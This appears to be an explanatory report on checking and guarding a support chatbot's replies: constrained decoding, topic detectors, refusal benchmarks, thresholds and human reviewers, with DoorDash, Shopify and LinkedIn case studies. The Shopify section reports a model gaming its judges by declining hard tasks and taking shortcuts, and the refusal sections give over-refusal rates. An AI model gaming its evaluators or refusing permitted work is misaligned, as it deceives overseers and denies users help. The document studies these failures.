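A language classifier predicts which language a text is in and returns a confidence score. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used one to keep only English text and discarded anything that scored below 0.65. A reply as short as "OK, 50%" is probably too short for such a classifier to identify its language reliably.

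### Valid form, wrong content

The firm's app might need the assistant's answer as data that other software can read:

`{"reason": "restaurant_closed", "pay_percent": 100}`

A schema describes what such data must look like. The firm's schema might require both fields, list the permitted reasons and limit the pay to a whole number from 0 to 100. The output above meets all these conditions, but its pay figure contradicts the help article, which gives half pay.

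The firm can enforce the schema in two ways. A validator checks the finished output, and the software generates another if it fails. Restricted generation prevents the failure in the first place. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how it works:

1. The software works out which tokens the schema allows next, given the text so far.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
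3. The software rules out the forbidden tokens and samples from the rest.
4. It adds the chosen token and repeats the process until the output is complete.

After `"pay_percent":` the model can write a number but not the word "half".

Geng and colleagues tested six restricted-generation tools on nearly 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. The best tool supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's services supported the fewest, but their outputs rarely violated the schemas they accepted. Restriction can speed up or slow down generation. On one set of schemas, generating a token took 15 milliseconds without restriction. One tool cut this to 6 by skipping ahead where the schema allowed only one continuation, while another took 30.

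Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Four of them produced valid output on 11 to 13 tasks without constrained decoding, and all five produced valid output on every task with it. Constrained decoding also removed some content errors, because a model that had written a price as text now had to write a number.

Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for models whose requests to other software were already valid.

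The firm could put some of its pay policy into the schema by allowing only 0 or 50 in the pay field, which would prevent the assistant from writing 100. But if fees double on public holidays, it would have to choose a wrong value, so the schema should also include "unknown".

### Detecting questions and replies outside the topic

The simplest topic check uses an embedding model to measure how similar a question is to the product's instructions or to a list of permitted topics. A trained classifier usually does better, but it needs example questions, and a team has none from users before launch.

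Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) generated the examples it needed to train a check for off-topic questions. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) first defined an off-topic question as one irrelevant to the scope set by the product's instructions, and listed awkward cases such as very short or multilingual questions. They then had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of product instructions and user questions, half of them off-topic. They varied the pairs by changing the subject and length, inserting random seed words and adjusting settings such as temperature. They trained small classifiers on some of the pairs.

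| Check | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told in its instructions to refuse off-topic questions | 97% | 94% |
| Embedding similarity | 42% | 97% |

These results come from about 17,000 held-out pairs, also written by GPT-4o. On pairs written by a Llama model, the trained classifier's catch rate fell to 94%, and real users' questions may differ more from GPT-4o's. Off-topic questions are much rarer in most products than in this test. If they made up 2% of the courier assistant's questions and the classifier kept the same error rates, about a third of the questions it flagged would be on-topic.

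GovTech has used the detector internally since September 2024. It checks the user's question, but the courier's question about pay was on topic, so only a check on the reply could catch the tax tip. *Fence* (2026) describes newer checks that examine the reply. One compares both the question and the reply with a definition of the permitted topic, and another checks the reply against guidelines for the assistant's behaviour. Small models trained on synthetic examples did better than simple prompts to a large model.

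Scripted dialogue rules give a team more control over the next step in a conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which developers write these rules in a language called Colang. A model first reduces each message to a short standard form, so that "place is shut, do I still get paid?" might become "ask about pay for closed restaurant". If the developer has written a rule for that form, the rule sets the next step; otherwise the model does. The firm could write a rule that answers every tax question with the same referral, but this rule would not apply to a question about pay.

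### Keeping to instructions in long conversations

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow instructions set by a product, using 507 conversations that averaged 11 turns. Experts wrote roughly ten yes-or-no criteria for the last reply in each conversation, and a judge model checked whether the reply met them. GPT-5 met all the criteria in 72.8% of conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 67.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 53.8%.

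The experts kept only conversations in which a model had already failed, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. Requiring a model to meet every criterion also lowers the scores. A model that met each of ten criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten 74% of the time.

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 14 newer models also became less likely to meet every rule as rules were added. Programs checked format rules, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and judge models checked rules about things like tone or audience. The average pass rate on format tasks fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three. The best model on format, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every rule in 48.4% of tasks, and the best on the other rules, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 76.5%. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns.

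Length does matter in much longer conversations. Canaverde and colleagues ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models, most of them open. When users set one rule at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. When users added rules one at a time, up to three, it fell by 63%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by 40% when rules were added. A courier at a closed restaurant is unlikely to send 50 messages, so the delivery firm should probably worry more about how many instructions it gives the model than about long conversations.

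Models that break a user's instruction usually haven't forgotten it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether seven models would keep following a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, up to the twelfth turn. The models followed the rule and completed the task in 62.4% to 100% of cases. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the rule correctly when asked. The test was small, with 125 replies per model, but it suggests that teams have to check an assistant's replies, because they learn little by asking whether it remembers its instructions.

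### When several rules apply at once

A company's rules often conflict within a single request. For instance, a customer with diabetes might ask a shop's assistant what to have for lunch, when the assistant is allowed to describe products but not to give medical advice. A good reply would describe the food without giving personal health advice. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies. Five models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases when tested on one rule at a time, but failed in 15.9% to 49.3% of cases when one reply had to satisfy several rules.

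GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, but it failed on 22% of requests that it should have passed to another team or channel. These requests raise a question of authority, as does a courier's demand for more than the standard pay. The researchers also sent 30 such requests to each of three American city chatbots, and 44 of the 90 replies were wrong. They chose the requests to expose failures, so the chatbots' everyday error rate is probably lower.

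Judge models also miss many of these errors. Gemini 3 Flash caught only 26% of the faulty replies that people had identified when it was given a company's full list of rules, but 70% when it was given a short note for each request on what the reply must include and avoid. A team can write such notes for its test questions, but a check on live replies usually has only the full list. The delivery firm could prepare notes for its most common questions and have the software select the right one.

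The firm can avoid relying on a judge for promises about pay. The assistant could fill in only the reason for the failed delivery, and the payroll software could look up the amount and insert it into a fixed sentence. A format check on the reason field would then help keep the assistant within its authority, though the assistant could still choose the wrong reason.

### Wrongful refusals

A check that is too strict refuses legitimate questions or blocks sound replies. Researchers usually measure wrongful refusals with harmless requests that sound harmful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known sets of these requests, XSTest (250 handwritten prompts) and OR-Bench (80,000 prompts). In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a judge model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The wrongful refusal rate is the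 share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal.

Current models do so well on the older test sets that *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the sets "close to saturated". A product's instructions and documents can still cause wrongful refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models wrongly refused more often when their instructions placed them in a legal setting. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a small Llama model refused harmless questions much more often when the retrieved documents contained harmful material. A courier's assistant might likewise refuse a harmless question after retrieving an article about assaults on couriers.

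These sets do not show whether an assistant refuses proper questions because it mistakes them for off-topic ones. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured this by giving each model the instructions of 21 specialised assistants. Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. These are the results in English:

| Model | Proper questions refused | Off-topic questions answered |
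|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |

All these models are at least a year old. The exam questions were also easier to recognise as off-topic than a tax question would be for a chatbot about pay. A team needs to measure both how often a model refuses off-topic questions and how often it refuses questions it should answer. In the last two rows, GPT-4o mini refused off-topic questions nearly as often as GPT-5, but it also refused a third of the questions it should have answered.

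Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each question to keep the model on task. With one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered none of the plainly off-topic questions, but it refused 43.4% of proper questions, up from 3.3%. The share of proper questions that GPT-5 answered fell by less than one percentage point with either version tested. The delivery firm would therefore have to retest the reminder whenever it changed models.

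### Setting the threshold

Many checks return a score, and the team sets the threshold above which the software acts. If missing a fault does *C* times as much harm as blocking a sound reply, the software should block a reply when the probability that it is faulty is above 1 / (1 + *C*). When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

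Chua and colleagues report that thresholds at GovTech are typically 0.4 to 0.6. If the scores were true probabilities, choosing a threshold in that range would mean treating the two errors as about equally harmful. The scores matched the actual share of off-topic questions well, but on test data in which half the questions were off-topic. If only 2% of couriers' questions were off-topic and they otherwise resembled the test data, a question with a score of 0.5 would have about a 2% chance of being off-topic. It would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance. Chua and colleagues recommend pilot tests and retraining on labelled questions from real users, which would help correct for this difference.

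NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* gives an example of a threshold blocking a cautious reply. The software replaces any reply that scores below 0.7 for trustworthiness. When a customer asks for a phone number, the assistant answers that it can't provide one but can help with questions. This reply scores 0.45, partly because the company's policy document contains no contact details, so the software blocks it. The replacement message in the sample code is probably more useful than the original reply because it offers to connect the customer with another agent. A replacement that only apologised would have been worse than the original.

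To catch the courier's tax tip, the firm should check each sentence separately, as with groundedness. It could train a small classifier to recognise tax advice. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a way to make realistic training examples for a similar check on health advice. The examples should include permitted sentences that mention tax, such as "Your weekly statement lists this payment, which you may need for your tax return." Otherwise the classifier may learn to flag any sentence containing the word "tax".

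The threshold also depends on what the software does with a flagged sentence. If it deletes only that sentence, a false alarm does the courier little harm. The firm might then judge that a missed piece of bad tax advice does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.09. If the software withholds the whole reply, the threshold should be much higher.

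## Experiments on people as the checkers

The delivery firm could pass a doubtful reply to an employee instead of withholding it, or send it to the courier with a link to the help article so that the courier can check it. Either plan works only if people look at the evidence and notice the error. Most people say they look, but experiments that record what people do are less reassuring. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 always and 39 never.

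### How often people accept a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants answered seven such questions and could consult ChatGPT on the same page. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification either way.

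The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no assistant. The rest consulted it on just over half the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure may overstate the harm, since the people who asked for help may have been the ones who would have got the question wrong anyway. A fairer measure is the share of all questions answered correctly, whether or not the participant consulted the assistant:

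| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

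The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They scored lower with and without the assistant, but they were no more likely to follow its wrong advice (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the limit). However, when they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with another wrong one 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% across all the experiments. A hurried reviewer who rewrites a reply may likewise replace one error with another.

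In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the result doesn't show whether the payment, the feedback or both helped. Even the paid group scored 19 percentage points lower with a wrong assistant than with none. The unpaid group scored 12 points lower, though chance could explain the difference between the groups.

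Reviewers who are unsure should pass the case to someone else, but wrong AI advice can also discourage them from doing so. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when people have a financial incentive to be accurate.

### Professionals

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts too, though less often than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram was shown with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,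 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones.

Other medical experiments do compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify. That is somewhat encouraging for the delivery firm, whose reviewers can check "half pay" against a single sentence.

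*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study, found that physicians' average accuracy improved even while they accepted errors. A firm that measures only average accuracy would miss the errors its reviewers let through.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages relevant to the answer, while for others the software picked them at random from other people's questions.

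In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but 0.13 is a small effect for a study of this size.

Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Counting this as checking is generous, because an address may reveal that a page is about the wrong subject but not whether it supports the claim. When people looked at random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations, and their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall.

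In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links to AI-generated results raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or invented. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the page, so the links prompted some checking, but not enough to affect the ratings.

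Real users' preferences follow a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between two models' answers. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The researchers estimated how strongly each type of citation was associated with winning the vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so users did not reliably vote against answers containing them. The analysis shows only a correlation, and users may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

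Accurate sources help people who open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. They were not told that it was right half the time. Its answers came with links to real, mostly accurate pages, an explanation, both, or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
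|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people agree more with the AI when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations made them agree more in both cases. People often agreed with wrong answers throughout, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

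Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Most of those who opened an accurate page still gave the wrong answer. Questions took an average of 2.1 minutes when people opened sources, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

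For the delivery firm, a link under each reply is therefore a poor substitute for a groundedness check. If a reply wrongly promises full pay, the link may make the courier more likely to believe it. The firm should have software confirm that the article supports the reply before adding the link.

### Confidence labels, highlighting and answering first

Warren and colleagues also tested whether labels help people judge an answer. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

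On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence label, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. Both differences were 0.15 points, so the label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. A well-calibrated label might still be useful, but an incorrect one would mislead people just as easily.

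People also interpret confidence scores differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people beforehand. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If a courier read "85% confident" that way, the label would lead him to check less, even though it was meant to make him more careful.

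Marking the doubtful words is more specific than labelling the whole answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw low-confidence text in orange, and others also saw high-confidence text in green. Both versions reduced trust, although designers would expect the green text to increase it. Lower trust would be useful if it applied mainly to wrong answers, but the experiment did not test that. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

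Explanations can help people catch an AI's wrong answer when they expose the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, the AI wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy even when they came with visual explanations.

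Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that comes close to testing this, in which AI gave doctors either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the benefit did not depend on the doctor going first. However, doctors working with the AI did not necessarily outperform the AI alone, which suggests that adding a human reviewer to a good automatic check may not improve it.

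### Reviewing code

Programmers who review AI-written code have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because they can run the code. A failing test gives immediate feedback, like the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but only about faults that someone thought to test for.

Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers finished their tasks faster when software highlighted the parts of generated code they would probably need to edit. The programmers also preferred the highlighted version. Working faster doesn't necessarily mean catching a larger share of faults, so a team needs to measure both to judge its review process.

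*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's findings to software teams. It argues that developers who accept code with little scrutiny gradually lose their understanding of the system, and that misplaced confidence keeps them from noticing. This is an argument by analogy, since puzzles with one short answer differ greatly from a change to a large program. If it is right, though, developers' own accounts of how carefully they check code will be poor evidence of the errors they catch.

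A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known faults in some of the changes it sends for review. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted faults, their catch rate is 75%, with a likely range of about 60% to 86%. The team should also record how long each review takes, and remove any planted faults that reviewers missed before releasing the code to users.

### Handing doubtful replies to a person

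In the earlier example with 10,000 replies, the check flagged 240 of the 300 faulty ones and 485 sound ones. Suppose the firm sends all 725 to an employee, who accepts and rejects them at the rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments:

| What happens to flagged replies | Faulty replies that reach couriers | Sound replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks them all | 60 | 485 |
| Reviewer, rates from the first experiment | about 252 | about 35 |
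| Reviewer, rates with payment and feedback | about 198 | about 38 |

At the first experiment's rates, the reviewer would release most of the sound replies that the check had flagged, but also most of the faulty ones. The check alone would stop 80% of the 300 faulty replies, while the check and the reviewer together would stop only 48, or 16%. The 725 reviews would take roughly 25 hours at about two minutes each.

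Real reviewers should do better than this, because they would know that the check had flagged each reply and could find the answer in the help article. Defenders of human review can also cite results from professionals who examine the original evidence themselves. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. Their accuracy improved with AI assistance more often than it fell. It fell in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% the pathologist had adopted the AI's error.

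The 0.2% is a share of all observations, so it doesn't give the pathologists' catch rate. They would have adopted one in ten of the AI's errors if it had been wrong in 2% of observations, or half of them if it had been wrong in 0.4%. The result supports using that AI with those pathologists, but a less accurate model could do more harm even if they checked it just as carefully.

Evidence from daily work is also milder than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. Researchers who tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had used the chatbot did little better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments wholesale. Unlike reviewers of chatbot replies, however, the doctors had the patient in front of them, and the test did not measure how many of the chatbot's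 errors they noticed.

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate over-reliance because participants have little at stake, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments the wrong answers were ones people already found tempting. They may also understate it, because the assistants in two of the experiments were wrong about half the time, which gave participants many chances to become suspicious. A reviewer who sees an error in one reply out of 33 has less reason to stay alert. Sending reviewers only flagged replies helps, because about a third of those would be faulty.

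The delivery firm could also hide the assistant's reply from the reviewer at first. The reviewer would read the courier's question and the help article, enter the amount of pay, and then see the reply only if its amount differed. The trial by Everett and colleagues doesn't show that this order is better, but reviewers can't copy "full pay" from a reply they haven't seen. If the reviewer can't find the amount, the firm should keep the reply on hold. The firm can also mix in old replies with known faults and tell reviewers at once which ones they missed. This would give reviewers the kind of feedback that Shaw and Nave used in their third experiment, and let the firm measure how many errors reviewers catch.

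## Reports from engineering teams that run these systems

Companies rely heavily on human reviewers, even though experiments show that reviewers often accept wrong answers. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed other developers between April and November 2025. Agents are systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps and can use other software.

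### Who checks deployed agents

The survey drew 306 responses, and the main results cover the 86 from people whose systems were in production or in a pilot. According to the abstract, 74% of them "depend primarily on human evaluation". But every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation, which let them choose several methods. About 23 of them chose human review, 16 a judge model and 13 fixed rules. Most of these teams therefore use human review, but the answers don't show that they depend mainly on it. Human review also includes experts who label test questions during development, so the 74% is not the share of products in which a person reads each output.

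Pan and colleagues recruited the 31 at Berkeley events, through an online course and on social networks, so they are not a random sample. If they were, the true share would probably lie between 57% and 86%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Two more headline results come from small samples. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Eleven of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge. The paper summarises this as reliability, but the category also covers speed, computing resources and growth in the number of users.

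The interviews are more useful because the teams explained why they work this way. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Programmers can run tests on generated code, but a team that automates insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also used human review. Some teams sent experts the outputs with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample helps a team find faulty outputs that its judge scored highly.

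Teams also limited the harm that an error could do. Six gave their agents read-only access to data, and three ran theirs in a copy of the real system. Most could use slow checks, since 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background while their users did something else. Slow checks don't suit users who need an answer right away, such as the courier outside a closed restaurant.

### DoorDash's two-stage check

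DoorDash's support chatbot is the closest real counterpart to the invented delivery firm's assistant. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it answers couriers. The software summarizes the problem described in the conversation, finds similar past cases, and gives the model the help articles that resolved them.

The model sometimes gave outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash, which the team traced to its training on public text such as Reddit discussions. The team first tried a sophisticated model to check the replies, but found it too slow and expensive. It replaced that model with two stages:

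1. Software compares the reply with successive segments of the help article. If the reply closely matches one, the software releases it.
2. If not, a language model receives the reply, the article and the conversation. It checks whether the article supports the reply, whether the reply fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy.

If a reply fails the second stage, the system can generate another and check that one too, or pass the courier to a human agent. Jia and colleagues prefer to use the human agent because retries are slow and relatively few replies fail.

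The team reports that the check reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%, but doesn't give the starting rates. A fall in hallucinations from 10% of replies to 1% would spare couriers 900 faulty replies in every 10,000, while a fall from 0.5% to 0.05% would spare them 45. The team also doesn't say how many sound replies the check stopped. That number matters because a system could eliminate the chatbot's hallucinations by passing every courier to a human agent. There was no comparison group, and the team was improving its articles and prompts at the same time, which may account for part of the fall.

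The figures are surprising given the design. If the check alone caused the fall in hallucinations, the first stage must have flagged at least 90% of them, because a reply that passes the first stage never reaches the second. A first stage that performed like the similarity checks in Sinha's test would send most replies to the slower model and still miss a third of the subtle errors. DoorDash's errors may have been less subtle and easier to distinguish from the content of its articles.

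The 99% is harder to explain, because similarity to an article is weak evidence of whether a reply complies with policy. The first stage can also pass a reply that closely copies the wrong article, such as the one on orders cancelled by customers.

### What a second stage saves and misses

Suppose the delivery firm's first check takes 0.05 seconds and its second takes 2 seconds. If one reply in ten needs the second check, the average delay is 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 seconds, but nine couriers in ten wait 0.05 seconds and the tenth waits 2.05. If the tenth courier's reply fails, and a new one takes 3 seconds to write and also needs both checks, the total wait could be 7.1 seconds.

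Using two checks in sequence also changes which replies the firm stops. Suppose 300 of 10,000 replies are faulty. The first check sends 1,000 replies to the second, including 240 of the faulty ones. The second check catches 80% of the faulty replies it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Second check on every reply | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the second check | 10,000 | 1,000 |
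| Average delay | 2 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Faulty replies stopped | 240 | 192 |
| Sound replies stopped | 485 | 38 |

The two-stage design is much cheaper and stops far fewer sound replies, but it lets 108 faulty replies reach couriers instead of 60. The firm could reduce the risk by sending every reply that mentions an amount of money to the second check, even if it closely matches an article.

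Blocking checks can also prevent a product from showing an answer as the model writes it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an average answer time of 10.7 seconds. Users liked seeing the first part early, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails to allow this, presumably because those guardrails examine the complete answer.

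### Simulated customers

DoorDash later used automated grading to test fixes for a fault in the chatbot's design. Human reviewers had noticed that the chatbot misread data and suggested policies that did not exist. The team suspected that the model was getting too much raw information. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested this.

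A language model turned past support conversations into test scenarios, each with a customer's story, manner and goal. Another model played the customer, asking questions, objecting to poor answers and eventually demanding a human agent. The software supplied mock order data so the chatbot could behave as it would with a real customer. A judge model then marked whether each conversation contained a hallucination. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and revised the judge's prompt until precision and catch rate were high enough, but it does not publish either figure.

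The team fixed this by giving the model a structured summary of the case, instead of the raw history, when it wrote its reply. For the invented courier, the summary might record that the restaurant was closed, he had reported it and he had not collected the meal. The team tried dozens of versions. Some early ones left out important details, and others were still cluttered. The team could run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes.

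According to Warne and colleagues, the final version reduced hallucinations in the simulations by 90%, and the improvement carried over to real conversations. The 90% figure from 2024 came from a check that stopped faulty replies. This time the chatbot wrote fewer of them, which helps every customer without adding a check that could block a sound reply.

This account also doesn't give starting rates. The scenarios came from conversations that had gone wrong, so the reduction may be smaller on ordinary conversations. Using the same judge to choose among dozens of versions tends to favour one that benefits from the judge's mistakes. DoorDash releases changes through an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly divided users, and then monitors live conversations. The monitoring uses the same evaluations, so it could repeat the judge's mistakes, but staff still read conversations themselves.

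DoorDash now has more than 50 evaluations and sometimes requires a pass rate as high as 99.9% before release. A run of 200 conversations is too small to establish a 99.9% pass rate, even if all of them pass. To be reasonably confident of that rate, the team would need roughly 3,000 passes in a row, which would take about 75 minutes at the reported speed. The judge would also have to miss very few failures.

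### Products tuned to satisfy a judge

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, ran into this problem when it trained a model using its judges' scores. Its *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 conference talk, describes Sidekick, an assistant for shop owners. At least three product experts labelled real conversations, and engineers revised the judges' prompts so that their scores would match the experts' labels. Agreement between judge and experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.02 to 0.61, close to the 0.69 among the experts.

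Shopify then rewarded the model in training for outputs that its judges and format checks approved. The model learned to get rewards without completing the task. It sometimes explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. When a shop owner asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for customers tagged "enabled" instead of using the account status field. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on replies from a model trained to get its approval.

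After engineers updated the checks to recognise these tricks, format validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The resulting assistant's conversation quality matched that of a version trained on example answers, so the extra training did not clearly improve it.

LinkedIn's support system also uses automated scores to revise its own instructions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe software that writes variants of the assistant's instructions, combines the best and tests the results, usually every week. It discards any variant that breaks fixed business rules. In a simulation with 100 support interactions, the full system hallucinated in less than 0.1% of replies, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for three simpler systems.

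The simulation is too small to establish a hallucination rate as low as 0.1%, even though the team ran each interaction several times. The judge was GPT-4.1, which also scores the system's instructions. On a separate set of 100 conversations, the automated evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. If it misses even a modest share of hallucinations, the true rate could be well above 0.1%.

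LinkedIn's live experiment is stronger evidence that the system as a whole was useful. For two weeks, the company randomly assigned users to the old or new assistant. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, based on more than 88,000 conversations. For cancellations, it rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. User ratings and satisfaction scores did not fall.

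A conversation that ends without a human agent may still have given the courier a wrong answer. A courier who believed a false promise of full pay, for example, would have no reason to ask for a person until the payment arrived. The new system changed the instructions, the retrieval and the evaluation at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much the evaluation contributed.

### What happens to doubtful replies

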